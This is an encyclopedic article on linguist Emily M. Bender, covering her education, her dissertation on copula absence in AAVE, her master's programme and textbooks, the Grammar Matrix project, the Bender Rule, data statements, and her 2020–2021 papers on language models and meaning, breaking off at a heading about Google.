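# Emily M. Bender: her career in linguistics and her public criticism of AI

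## Education, university posts and teaching

Emily M. Bender is an American linguist at the University of Washington and one of the best-known critics of the claims companies and journalists make about artificial intelligence. She spent about twenty years writing grammars for computers and teaching engineers how language works before she became known outside her field for that criticism. In 2024 she was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society.

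Computational linguistics is the study of language with computational methods. Its engineering side, natural language processing (NLP), produces tools such as translation programs, spelling checkers and chatbots. Syntax is the study of how words combine into phrases and sentences. Semantics is the study of what words and sentences mean, including how "the dog bit the postman" differs in meaning from "the postman bit the dog", though both contain the same words. A language model is a program that learns from a body of text to predict text. Given the opening of a sentence, it assigns a probability to each word that might come next. In *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, the slides of a talk about her career, Bender describes such a program as a model of the distribution of word forms in text. Large language models (LLMs) are the very big ones behind chatbots such as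 ChatGPT.

### From Berkeley to Washington

Bender completed a degree in linguistics at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1995, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*. She spent 1993–1994 at Tohoku University in Sendai, Japan, on a fellowship from the Japanese education ministry, and wrote her honours thesis on how to fit kanji, the Chinese-derived characters of written Japanese, into language courses. Berkeley gave her its University Medal, which goes to one graduating student a year. She then earned an MA in 1997 and a PhD in 2000, both at Stanford.

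Bender joined the HPSG and LinGO projects at Stanford, according to her department's biography at the University of Washington. HPSG, or Head-driven Phrase Structure Grammar, is a theory that describes words and phrases as bundles of features that must fit together. For instance, the verb "sleeps" requires a singular subject. The LinGO group used the theory to write the English Resource Grammar, a machine-readable grammar of English, and Bender worked on it as a research assistant. Linguists wrote its rules by hand rather than using a program to infer them from text.

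After her doctorate, Bender spent a year at Berkeley as a lecturer and postdoctoral researcher, and then a year, 2001–2002, as grammar engineer for Japanese at the company YY Technologies. A grammar engineer writes and tests the rules a program uses to analyse sentences. Bender continued to work on Japanese, and in 2016 she published *Jacy*, a book on a computer grammar of the language, with Melanie Siegel and Francis Bond.

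Bender returned to Stanford for a temporary post in 2002 and moved to the University of Washington in 2003 as acting assistant professor. She became assistant professor in 2004, associate professor in 2010 and full professor in 2014. She has directed the university's computational linguistics laboratory since 2004, and has had adjunct posts in computer science since 2006 and in the Information School since 2022. She held the Nostrand endowed professorship from 2019 to 2022 and holds the Wyckoff endowed professorship for 2024 to 2027. Her main research project over these years was the Grammar Matrix, software that produces a starter grammar from a description of a language.

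### The dissertation

Bender's dissertation is equally a work of syntax and of sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies with social life. It examines the absence of the copula (the verb forms "is" and "are") in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety that many Black Americans speak. A speaker of AAVE can say "She is my piano teacher", "She's my piano teacher" or "She my piano teacher". All three are grammatical in AAVE and mean very nearly the same thing.

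William Labov, who did much to found the modern study of such variation, had explained the missing verb as a matter of sound. He argued that speakers contract "is" to "'s" and then drop the "'s". If so, the verb should be missing only where speakers can also contract it. Slides posted at the University of Washington give a counterexample: "How old you think his baby?" is grammatical in AAVE, but "How old you think his baby's?" is not. Bender (2000), in *Dissertation available*, the announcement that carries her abstract, concludes that the absence is syntactic. She adds that even HPSG, a theory that stays close to the words people pronounce, needs a silent element to describe it. The university's syntax course still covered the case two decades later. The University of Washington's *Variation in the English Auxiliary System* (2022), a lecture from the course, compares several analyses and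 settles on the silent element.

The more unusual part of the dissertation is about how often speakers leave the verb out. They do so least often before a noun phrase ("She a nurse") and most often before "gonna", with location phrases, adjectives and "-ing" verbs in between. One study from East Palo Alto, California, gave each context a statistical weight, with higher numbers for contexts that favour leaving the verb out. The weight was 0.29 before a noun phrase, 0.66 before an "-ing" verb and 0.77 before "gonna". Researchers found roughly the same ranking in New York, Detroit, Los Angeles and Texas, though location phrases and adjectives sometimes change position.

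Whether speakers know this pattern or it merely emerges when they talk matters because linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky model knowledge of language, or "competence", as a system of rules that determines which strings of words are sentences of the language. Such a system can't represent how often speakers use a form, or what a turn of phrase conveys about the person who uses it. Bender (2004), in *On the Boundaries of Linguistic Competence*, which the journal *Lingua* published in 2005, objects that this boundary is partly a historical accident. Chomsky took the idea of a language as a set of sentences from the mathematics of formal languages, and later theories of the mind kept it. Bender knew of no evidence that speakers store their knowledge of grammar separately from their knowledge of frequency and social meaning.

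Speakers cannot report a frequency pattern by introspection, so Bender looked for it in their social judgements. She used the matched-guise experiment, in which listeners rate recordings of the same person speaking in two different ways. Since the voice is the same, a difference in the ratings should come from the way of speaking. Earlier experimenters had used samples of about 20 seconds to compare whole languages or dialects. Bender used samples of about two and a half seconds and varied only whether the speaker said "is". She reasoned that if leaving out "is" makes a woman sound less educated, then leaving it out where AAVE speakers seldom do so should make her sound even less educated. Only listeners who knew where the omission was rare could react that way.

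Each test sentence began with "Yeah I know her", continued with "She's teachin me piano" or "She's my piano teacher", and ended with "at Music World". Both versions were recorded with and without the "'s". Eight women who spoke both AAVE and standard English made the recordings, four reading the test sentences and four reading similar fillers. Thirty-five students at a Californian community college rated each recording on seven seven-point scales, judging how comical, confident, well educated, likeable, polite and reliable the speaker sounded, and how good a job she probably had. Eleven of the listeners spoke AAVE. Four were African Americans who knew AAVE but did not count themselves as speakers, seven were other people familiar with it, and thirteen did not know it.

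Listeners as a whole rated the speakers higher on every scale except "comical" when the verb was present. Fewer listeners showed the effect of context that Bender had predicted. The four African Americans who did not identify as AAVE speakers showed it in both conditions. They marked a missing verb down further before a noun (p = 0.009) and marked a present verb up further before "teachin" (p = 0.005). The AAVE speakers showed it only when the verb was present (p = 0.019). No other listeners showed it, which suggests that the pattern belongs to AAVE and is not something any English speaker could work out.

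In her 2000 abstract, Bender wrote that the experiment substantiated her hypothesis. In the later *Lingua* article she called the results suggestive but not conclusive, which is more accurate. The test for context used only the scales on which a listener had already distinguished the two forms, so the clearest result comes from three people. When the verb was missing, the AAVE speakers' ratings leaned significantly in the opposite direction from her prediction, which Bender reports in a footnote and does not explain. She also used only one set of sentences, and she suspected that the presence of a white experimenter with a computer, on a college campus, had led some listeners to judge by the standards of the wider society.

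Bender still held to the theoretical claim, arguing in *Socially meaningful syntactic variation in sign-based grammar* (2007) that models of competence should include social meaning and information about probability.

### The master's programme

In 2005 the University of Washington opened a professional master's programme in computational linguistics, now known as the CLMS, which Bender has directed from the start. It was designed for working programmers who wanted to change careers without a long absence from their jobs. *Building a Flexible, Collaborative, Intensive Master's Program in Computational Linguistics* (Bender, Xia and Bansleben, 2008) described the design in the programme's third year. Full-time students finished in twelve months, taking nine courses over three terms and spending the summer on an internship or a thesis. Part-time students needed two or three years. Linguistics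 graduates also applied, so the programme added a two-year timetable that gave them time to learn computer science and statistics first. An advisory board with members from Google, Microsoft, IBM, Boeing and other companies helped plan the curriculum.

Students in Bender's programme needed programming skills and a university course in probability before they started. They then took phonetics and syntax, followed by four courses in NLP. The first covered "shallow" techniques, which work on the surface of a text: splitting it into words, labelling parts of speech, and building language models. The second covered "deep" techniques, which recover the structure and meaning of sentences. The third was on machine learning, and students programmed many of the algorithms themselves. Overall, the curriculum covered statistical methods about as much as grammar. In the fourth NLP course, students built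 a complete system together. The 2006 class made a question-answering program and entered it in TREC, a competition for information-retrieval systems. In 2008, fourteen years before ChatGPT, the class was working on a chatbot for the Loebner Prize, a contest modelled on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

In every course, the teachers covered how to resolve ambiguity, evaluate a system, and deal with more than one language, because these topics would not fit into any single course.

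Online teaching began with a trial of the syntax course in autumn 2007. The university streamed the class live so that people elsewhere could join the discussion, whereas most distance courses at the time relied on text that students read on their own. Three courses were to run this way in 2008–2009.

Seventy students enrolled in the programme in its first three years, about thirty of them full time. By the time of the paper, thirteen had finished, at least nine of whom had jobs related to the field, and another twelve expected to graduate that year. A survey by the university's outreach division found 34 programmes in the United States and Western Europe, and apparently only one other American university enrolled as many students. Bender and colleagues also surveyed students and alumni, and two thirds of those who replied found the programme very intense but well worth it. Their own survey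 is weak evidence of quality, since they ran the programme, fewer than half of the seventy replied, and only five graduates answered the questions about their current jobs. The enrolment figures are more reliable, as is their admission in the paper that the intensity kept a number of students from finishing within the year.

The curriculum's designers had not planned to cover ethics, but in 2016 Lesley Carmichael, a member of the advisory board, suggested that students should learn about it. Bender first taught a seminar called "Ethics and NLP" in the winter of 2017, and later renamed it "Societal Impacts of Language Technology". She asked students what harm language technology could do, which problems were unique to it, and what developers should do about them.

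### The textbooks

Bender's first textbook was the second edition of *Syntactic Theory: A Formal Introduction* (2003), written with Ivan Sag and Thomas Wasow, who had both sat on her dissertation committee. The CLMS syntax course draws on the book. Students in the course build a grammar for a fragment of English piece by piece, stating each rule exactly and keeping it consistent with the earlier ones.

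Bender wrote her next textbook alone, for readers who would never take such a course. When she reviewed NLP papers, she recalls, she often thought, "These people don't know the first thing about how language works!" Her response was *Linguistic Fundamentals for Natural Language Processing: 100 Essentials from Morphology and Syntax* (Bender, 2013). The book has a hundred short numbered entries on morphology (how words are built from smaller meaningful parts) and syntax, with examples from many languages.

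Entry 1 states that morphology and syntax make the difference between a sentence and a "bag of words". In engineering, a bag-of-words program counts which words occur in a text and ignores their order. This is often enough to tell a sports report from a recipe, but not to tell whether the dog bit the postman or the postman bit the dog. Restoring the word order is not enough either, because some languages, as later entries explain, mark who did what to whom with endings on the noun or agreement on the verb. A designer who knows about case endings can at least see why a program that assumes English word order will go wrong on those languages.

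Chris Dyer (2015), a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who reviewed the book for the journal *Computational Linguistics*, thought its great strength was the range of phenomena it covered by staying close to the data. He would have liked more theory, since rival theories can suggest different programs, and he found that Bender sometimes took one theoretical view for granted without mentioning others. In his summary, the book's premise was that knowing more linguistics would help engineers keep making progress. Bender had recommended using linguistic knowledge to design the features a program uses and to analyse its errors, but within a few years neural networks that learn their own features had taken over most of the design work.

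The second volume, *100 Essentials from Semantics and Pragmatics* (2019), is by Bender and Alex Lascarides, of the University of Edinburgh. Pragmatics is the study of what people do with meanings in a particular situation. Someone who answers "Yes" to "Is it raining?" commits herself to the claim that it is raining. Her listener may infer that she thinks he should take an umbrella, but she can fairly reply that she never said so. Bender (2020) introduces both books in the article *Linguistic Fundamentals for Natural Language Processing*, explaining that the first is about structure and the second is about how languages encode meaning and how people use it.

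Entry 3 of the second volume is headed "Natural language understanding requires commonsense reasoning". Bender (2018) illustrates the point in *100 Things You Always Wanted to Know about Semantics & Pragmatics*, a tutorial that she drew from her joint work with Lascarides as a step towards writing the book. She uses an example from the computer scientist Jerry Hobbs. In "John can open Bill's safe. He knows the combination", "he" is John, but if the second sentence is "He should change the combination", "he" is Bill. The grammar hardly differs, so to choose correctly a reader has to know that safes have combinations, that whoever knows the combination can open the safe, and that a new combination will shut an intruder out. The reader must also assume that the two sentences are connected: in the first version the second sentence explains how John can open the safe, and in the other the first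 sentence gives Bill his reason to act. Current language models routinely resolve pronouns of this kind, so the example no longer separates people from programs, but it is still a good demonstration of how much readers must supply that isn't in the words.

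## The Grammar Matrix and the rule to name the language

Bender started the Grammar Matrix, a software project for linguists, with Dan Flickinger and Stephan Oepen in late 2001, and has led it ever since. It produces starter precision grammars, which are machine-readable sets of rules meant to accept only well-formed sentences and to give each its meaning. She and her students worked with more than a hundred languages through the project, and her early objections to the way NLP researchers treat language draw on that experience.

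### How a precision grammar works

An HPSG grammar describes each word and phrase with a feature structure, which is a set of features with a value for each. For the noun "cat", the feature PER (person) has the value 3, and NUM (number) has no fixed value, since the noun can be singular or plural. A value can also be another feature structure, or a list of them. The entry for a verb has one list for its subject and another for its complements, such as an object. Each item on these lists describes the kind of phrase that can serve as that subject or complement.

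Every feature structure has a type, and the types form a hierarchy. A type inherits the constraints on all the types above it, and it can have more than one parent. A grammarian can therefore state once that a certain class of nouns needs an article, instead of repeating this in the entries for "cat", "dog" and thousands of others.

Words combine by unification, which merges two descriptions into one that holds the information in both. It fails if they conflict:

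- [PER 3] and [NUM sg] give [PER 3, NUM sg].
- [NUM number] and [NUM sg] give [NUM sg], because *sg* (singular) is a subtype of the general type *number*.
- [NUM sg] and [NUM pl] fail, because no type in the hierarchy is both singular and plural.

*20 years of the Grammar Matrix* (Zamaraeva, Curtis and colleagues, 2022), a review that Bender co-wrote, illustrates this with "The cat sleeps". A rule for singular nouns sets the number of "cat" to singular. The entry for "sleeps" has a slot for a third-person singular subject, so "the cat" unifies with that slot. In "The cats sleeps", the rule that adds "-s" to "cat" sets its number to plural, which clashes with the singular slot. The parser, the program that applies the grammar, therefore finds no structure for the string.

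When a sentence parses, the parser also returns its meaning in a notation called Minimal Recursion Semantics. Bender, Drellishak and colleagues, in *Grammar Prototyping and Testing with the LinGO Grammar Matrix Customization System* (2010), show the output for a sentence about a sleeping cat. Simplified, the output is cat(x), exist(x), sleep(e, x), where x is third person singular and e is an event in the present. The x in both "cat" and "sleep" shows that the cat is the one sleeping. Software can also use the grammar in reverse to generate the sentences that express such a representation.

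### From questionnaire to grammar

*The Grammar Matrix* (Bender, Flickinger and Oepen, 2002) reports that each earlier large HPSG grammar had taken 5 to 15 person-years and ran to 35,000 to 70,000 lines of code. Most of what their writers had learned was undocumented, so it seemed almost easier to start a new language from scratch. Bender and her co-authors compared the English Resource Grammar with a Japanese grammar and kept the parts of the English one that did not look specific to English. This shared core defines the basic features, how words combine with their dependents, and how meanings are built up, but leaves word order open. Linguists at a Norwegian university had basic sentences parsing with reasonable meanings within two hours of downloading the Matrix.

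The core alone cannot parse a sentence of any language. From 2005 the project added libraries of stored analyses of phenomena found in many but not all languages, such as case marking. A linguist now describes a language on a web form, and the system saves the answers in a "choices file" and checks them for gaps and contradictions. It then adds the matching analyses to the core and outputs a grammar. The LinGO Grammar Matrix's *Matrix customization and download page* (2025) has more than twenty sections of questions.

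Suppose a linguist wants a grammar for an invented language in which the verb comes last and suffixes mark the subject and object. The stems are English to keep the example readable.

| Section | Answer | What the system adds to the core |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | Verb last, no articles | Rules that place a verb after its subject and object |
| Case | Nominative subjects, accusative objects | A feature CASE with the values *nom* and *acc* |
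| Lexicon | Nouns "dog" and "cat", transitive verb "chase" | Three entries; "chase" has a subject slot with [CASE nom] and an object slot with [CASE acc] |
| Morphology | "-ka" for nominative, "-ti" for accusative, one of them on every noun | Two rules, each of which adds a suffix and sets CASE |

Now she enters "dog-ka cat-ti chase". The suffix rules give "dog-ka" the value *nom* and "cat-ti" the value *acc*. The parser joins "cat-ti" to the verb, and [CASE acc] unifies with the object slot. It then joins "dog-ka" to the result, and [CASE nom] unifies with the subject slot. Both slots are full, so the grammar accepts the sentence and gives it the meaning dog(x), cat(y), chase(e, x, y). "Cat-ti dog-ka chase" gets the same meaning, since the endings show who is chasing whom.

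"Dog-ka cat-ka chase" fails because both nouns are nominative. Either could be the subject, but neither will unify with the object slot, which needs [CASE acc].

The linguist runs the grammar on a list of such sentences, good and bad. The grammar lacks coverage if it rejects a good sentence and overgenerates if it accepts a bad one. For example, if she had forgotten to specify that "chase" takes an accusative object, the grammar would have accepted "dog-ka cat-ka chase". She also checks the meanings and the number of analyses, because a grammar that finds forty readings for a simple sentence has a mistake in it.

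The project's developers test new libraries in the same way, using both real languages and invented ones that represent combinations nobody has yet reported. Olga Zamaraeva, for instance, invented a language with separate verb endings for statements, yes–no questions and "who" or "what" questions. She didn't know at the time that Makah, a language of the Pacific Northwest, has exactly this system.

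The final test uses languages that played no part in development. *Grammar Customization with the LinGO Grammar Matrix* (Bender 2010) reports results for seven of them. The share of grammatical sentences with a correct analysis ranged from 37% for Hausa to 100% for Jingulu, an Australian language, and no grammar accepted more than 12% of the ungrammatical sentences. These are good results, but the test sentences covered only phenomena that the libraries were supposed to handle.

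### The Wambaya test

Bender (2008), in *Evaluating a Crosslinguistic Grammar Resource*, gave the Grammar Matrix a harder test. She wrote a grammar for a very different language, Wambaya, and ran it on a text not written for testing. Wambaya is a recently extinct language of northern Australia. Its clauses need a small cluster in second position that marks tense and agrees with the subject and object. Otherwise word order is free, and even the parts of one noun phrase can be separated. In a sentence that means "his mother gave him milk with grog in it", the word for "with grog" comes first and the word for "milk" comes last, but their matching case and gender show that they belong together.

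This was hard to handle with the shared core. In most HPSG grammars, a verb's object slot disappears once an object fills it, so a modifier at the other end of the sentence has nothing to attach to. Bender changed the Wambaya grammar so that filled slots stay visible, and a word meaning "with grog" can then modify "milk".

Bender worked from a descriptive grammar by the linguist Rachel Nordlinger, using its 794 example sentences for development. After 210 hours, her own grammar gave correct analyses for 91% of them. She then tested it on a transcribed story, "The two Eaglehawks", leaving out 20 sentences that also appeared among the examples. Without changes, her grammar gave a correct meaning to 50% of the remaining 72. After she added the missing vocabulary and adjusted some spelling rules, the figure rose to 76%.

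The 76% is a fair measure of the grammar's rules, since any sentence with an unknown word fails for a trivial reason, but the 50% is closer to what a user would get with a new text. A sentence also counted as correct if the right analysis was among those the grammar found, about twelve per sentence. Bender trained a statistical model on the development sentences to choose between these analyses, and it ranked the right one first 75% of the time, compared with 18% for a random choice. The 210 hours exclude Nordlinger's work, which she estimated at about 28 months, and the time of the Wambaya speakers who taught her.

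To estimate how much the Grammar Matrix had helped, Bender counted the parts of its core that the grammar used, since she could not write the same grammar again without it. Leaving aside types that merely combine parts of speech, the grammar used 59% of the core's types, and she had to modify only 4%. The unused types included the core's whole treatment of how verbs combine with their subjects and objects. Bender concluded that this treatment, which had seemed universal based on English and Japanese, belonged in the word-order library as an option for languages that need it.

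### What the project gained later

Developers added twelve libraries between 2010 and the 2022 review, including ones for subordinate clauses, possession and "who" or "what" questions. The number of automatic tests grew from 130 to 527. Of these, 75 use sentences from 60 real languages in 40 families, and the rest use invented languages. Whenever someone changes the software, it can rebuild all the test grammars and compare their output with stored correct analyses. The median test has 17 sentences.

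Zamaraeva and colleagues think the main benefit is that linguists can now see how analyses interact. For example, the Grammar Matrix had a reasonable analysis of "and" and another of the links between distant parts of a sentence, but a grammar that combined them rejected the ordinary sentence "Monkeys sleep and eat bananas". The problem was discovered in Bender's grammar engineering course, and they doubt that anyone would have noticed it on paper. Other combinations worked better than expected. The system correctly analysed "Whose house is that?" in Jalkunan, a West African language, though nobody had written an analysis of "whose".

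Zamaraeva tested a hypothesis more directly with Paresi-Haliti, a language of Brazil whose basic word order is disputed among linguists. She generated one grammar with subject–object–verb order and one with free order, and ran both on 67 sentences. The grammars produced about 44 and 36 analyses per sentence, respectively, which was far too many. Tracing the cause revealed several clashes between libraries and an error in one library that had gone unnoticed for years. After repairs, both grammars averaged about four analyses per sentence, and the free-order grammar gave correct meanings to 42 of the 64 grammatical sentences, up from 36. Each grammar still accepted two of the three ungrammatical sentences. The experiment improved the software considerably but did not settle the word order question.

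Bender's AGGREGATION project tries to fill in the questionnaire automatically. Linguists who record endangered languages usually write each sentence on three lines: the words, a label for every meaningful part, and a translation. For the invented language above, the second line would read "dog-NOM cat-ACC chase". From enough examples, a program can infer that "-ka" is nominative and that the verb comes last. This method suits languages with only a dictionary, a descriptive grammar and a handful of translated texts, which is far too little to train a large language model from scratch. Bender hoped such grammars would help linguists analyse new recordings and spot constructions that no one had described. The inferred grammars grow quickly but also produce many spurious analyses. *AUTOLEX* (2022), another group's framework, has a related aim but looks for a language's general patterns in naturally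 occurring sentences.

Since 2019, students in Bender's course have started from inferred answers and then improved the grammars by hand. By 2023 the course had covered 133 languages, according to *Lessons from incremental development* (Bender, 2023).

### The case against writing grammars by hand

In *The Lexicon in the LinGO Grammar Matrix* (2004), Bender listed "Labor-intensive, expensive process" first among the challenges of precision grammars, and the Wambaya paper opens with the common complaint that hand-built grammars are too expensive and too brittle. The English Resource Grammar, under continuous development since 1993, covers between 85% and 95% of sentences in newspapers, Wikipedia and biomedical papers, and the rest need fallback techniques. Parsing is also slow and uses a lot of memory, which *Revisiting Supertagging for Faster HPSG Parsing* (2023) gives as one reason NLP makes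 so little use of it.

Learned systems don't have these gaps in the same form. A language model produces some output for any input, including typing errors and half-finished sentences. Today's chatbots translate, summarise and answer questions in many languages without a hand-written grammar. Precision grammars have lost out to learned systems as a way to make language products, though they can still help produce consistently labelled data for training other systems.

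Bender replies that a grammar is also a way to test claims about language. Anyone who writes one as a program has to commit to a specific analysis. She calls this "a feature, and not a bug", because the computer then shows which sentences the analysis gets wrong. The shared core includes claims about all languages, such as the claim that no grammar rule can remove any of the meaning that the words contribute. A new language can prove such a claim wrong, as Wambaya did with the core's treatment of subjects and objects. Linguists can't easily extract a comparable list of claims from a neural network's weights.

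That is a good reason for linguists to keep writing grammars, though it gives engineers no reason to use them. The method is also limited as science, because rival analyses may fit the stored sentences equally well and all pass the tests. Bender compared two versions of her own Wambaya grammar in *Reweaving a Grammar for Wambaya* (2010) and concluded, among other things, that linguistic analyses depend on the model around them.

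### Ignoring linguistics does not make a system universal

In the late 2000s, many NLP researchers saw it as an advantage that machine learning needed little help from linguists. Some called a system "language independent" if nobody had built knowledge of a particular language into it. Bender attacked this idea in a 2009 workshop paper whose title began "Linguistically Naïve != Language Independent" ("!=" means "does not equal" in programming). She recalls the argument in *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*, a 2019 essay in The Gradient.

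She argued that researchers keep the changes that raise their scores, so if all the test sentences are English, their designs will gradually adapt to English even if nobody writes any English rules. Only tests on other kinds of language can show whether this has happened. In her view, researchers who want a method that works across languages would do better to start from linguistic typology, the study of how languages vary and the limits of that variation.

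English does not represent other languages well. It has a standard spelling and puts spaces between words, whereas a program for Chinese, Japanese or Thai often has to start by working out where each word begins and ends. English words have few forms, and their order is fairly rigid. A program that learns which words tend to appear next to each other can do well on English, but in Wambaya an adjective may be at the other end of the sentence from its noun. English also has an enormous amount of digital text.

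Bender counted the languages in papers at the 2008 ACL conference and found that 63% of the studies were on English, while German and Chinese had 4% each. Another researcher, using a different method, found that 90% of the papers at the 2016 conference dealt with English. Bender thought peer review made the imbalance worse. Reviewers treated work on other languages as "language specific" and therefore less important, but did not apply that label to work on English. Authors helped hide the problem by not naming the language they had studied when it was English.

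In 2011 Bender advised researchers to state the name of the language, "even if it's English". Few did so until she complained on Twitter in November 2018 that "natural language" is not a synonym for English. In the spring of 2019 Nathan Schneider, Yuval Pinter, Robert Munro and Andrew Caines independently named the practice after her. The Bender Rule, which she called the bare minimum, is to always name the language you're working on.

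Authors can follow the rule by adding one word, yet many did not. Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022), in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, labelled nearly 1,000 conference papers by hand and used them to train programs that classified the rest of a collection of almost 14,000. At LREC, a conference on language resources, 80% to 90% of papers named their language, compared with 60% to 70% at the ACL conference. These shares had been stable for decades, apart from an improvement at ACL in 2020 that might reflect Bender's essay. The data end that year, so they don't show whether the improvement lasted.

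Bender's 2019 criticism of deep learning has held up less consistently. In a talk, Bender (2019) objected that researchers were training a separate system for each task and missing the structure of language itself. She argued that a language is a general-purpose tool and that a collection of single-task systems would not be one. Within a few years, single language models were doing many of these tasks. They also work in many languages, but a high score on an English test is still no evidence of how well they perform in the others.

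### Data statements

Naming the language is often not enough, because languages vary internally. As Bender's dissertation describes, "She my piano teacher" is grammatical in African American Vernacular English, but a grammar checker trained only on standard English would probably mark it as an error. Users could not tell from the label "English" that the training data included only the standard variety.

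Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, therefore proposed that a written description should accompany every dataset. Batya Friedman is a professor at the University of Washington's Information School. Their form asks for:

- the curation rationale: which texts the dataset contains, and why its makers chose them
- the language variety, with a standard code and a description in prose, including the dialect, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains in its summary
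- the demographics of the speakers or writers
- the demographics of the annotators, the people who labelled the data
- the situation in which people spoke or wrote
- the characteristics of the texts, such as genre and topic
- the quality of any recordings

Later versions of the data statement are longer. *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) also includes sections on preprocessing, limitations, ethical review, distribution and maintenance.

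Bender and Friedman expected data statements to help researchers say more precisely how far their results generalise, and to help developers see whom a system was likely to serve badly. They also thought the statements might spare companies some public embarrassment. Bender acknowledged in her 2019 essay that a data statement does not remove bias from a dataset. She argued only that the information makes it possible to address the problem. A data statement is also much easier to write for a few thousand sentences from known speakers than for billions of words from the web, whose writers are mostly anonymous. The 2021 paper on large language models addressed that difficulty in its call for developers to document their training data.

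## Two papers on language models, 2020 and 2021

In 2018 a blog post started a long argument on Twitter about whether a program can learn what language means from text alone. Bender thought it couldn't, and in 2020 she explained why in "Climbing towards NLU" (natural language understanding), a paper she wrote with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany. It won the award for best thematic paper at that year's ACL conference, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate. The paper makes a conceptual claim about what meaning is, which is still disputed, and predicts some things that language models would be unable to do. The best-known predictions turned out to be wrong.

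### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller begin by defining form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to convey, and it concerns something outside language, such as a window she wants open. They define meaning as the relation between the two, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression that someone can use to convey the intent *i*. Understanding an utterance means working out *i* from *e*, with the help of what the listener knows about the speaker and the situation.

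Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning relates expressions to intents, and intents are about things outside language.
2. A language model trains only on predicting strings of text, so its data contain expressions and no intents.
3. Nobody can work out the intents from the expressions alone.
4. Therefore a system that trains only on form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller tell a story to support the claim that expressions do not reveal intents. Two English speakers, A and B, are on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, but it knows no English and cannot see the islands. In time it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

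Small talk goes well, because it is mostly social and depends little on facts about the islands. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions and asks for improvements. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to answer such messages with praise, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus fails here, because a useful answer depends on knowing which things in the world the words stand for.

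They repeat the argument with a programming language. They argue that a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but given no sample inputs or outputs and no record of a program running, could not work out what a new program would do. They also cite research in which infants from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after a few sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not after watching Mandarin television.

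The octopus story treats failing to recognize an object and failing to answer questions about it as the same failure. An octopus that has never seen a coconut could not pick one out of a pile of objects, but it might still answer questions about coconuts well. Someone who has read a lot about bears can give decent advice about them without having met one. Bender and Koller expected this objection and replied that no amount of text would be enough, because people can always ask about a new situation.

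They also tried their examples on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Given the message about the bear, it produced fluent text that would not have helped A. It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and Bender and Koller argued that this task was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. A reader commenting on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, cites this claim as a favourite example of a failed sceptical prediction.

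The claim failed almost at once. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, two months before the conference, reported 100% accuracy on two-digit addition when the prompt included worked examples. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, so later changes in how companies train models can't explain the mistake.

### *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) ask whether researchers should be building ever larger language models at all. They point out that BERT, a Google model from 2019, had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Two years later, Google's Switch-C had 1.6 trillion. Timnit Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The fourth author was Angelina McMillan-Major. Bender lists McMillan-Major in her CV as a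 doctoral student and Mitchell as a graduate of the Washington master's programme.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discusses environmental harm. It compares the roughly 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide an average person emits in a year with an earlier study's estimate of 284 tonnes for training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design. Bender and her colleagues asked who would be harmed by these emissions. Rising seas will probably put the Maldives under water by 2100, yet nobody was building similar models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. Later in 2021, Google researchers who had the actual data calculated that the 284-tonne figure was 88 times too high. That error does not affect the question of who is harmed, or the paper's warning that running a model for users may take far more energy than training it.

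Their second concern was the training data. Internet text overrepresents young people and rich countries, and companies narrow the range further when they collect and filter it. OpenAI chose the web pages for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where about two thirds of American users were men. Another widely used collection left out any page containing a word from a list of obscenities, which also removed pages where gay and transgender people wrote about themselves. A larger dataset is therefore not necessarily more diverse, and it is harder to check. Bender and her co-authors call the backlog of undocumented data "documentation debt" and recommend collecting no more text than a team can document. This recommendation builds on Bender's earlier work on data statements.

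"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). It describes the model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to the probabilities of how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". Readers are used to text written by people, so they look for an intent and mistake the output for communication. This can cause serious harm even in translation. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

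"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) recommends that researchers document their data and weigh the costs of their work. It also recommends that they consider how a system fits their goals and whom it might affect before they build it, and that they look for methods that don't depend on ever larger models.

Yoav Goldberg, an NLP researcher at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, published a criticism of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in January 2021. He thought the paper was wrong to focus on size, because most of the harms it describes, apart from energy use, don't depend on it. A small model can also learn slurs from its data or mislead a reader. He also objected that the paper presents one political view of what a model should learn as if it were the only one. Some users need a model of language as people use it, including the offensive parts. Goldberg was largely right about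 size. Much smaller models now write well enough to mislead people, which leaves documentation and energy as the concerns that grow with scale. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, thinks *Stochastic Parrots* should have been two papers, one on valid ethical concerns and another on the claim about meaning.

### The dispute at Google

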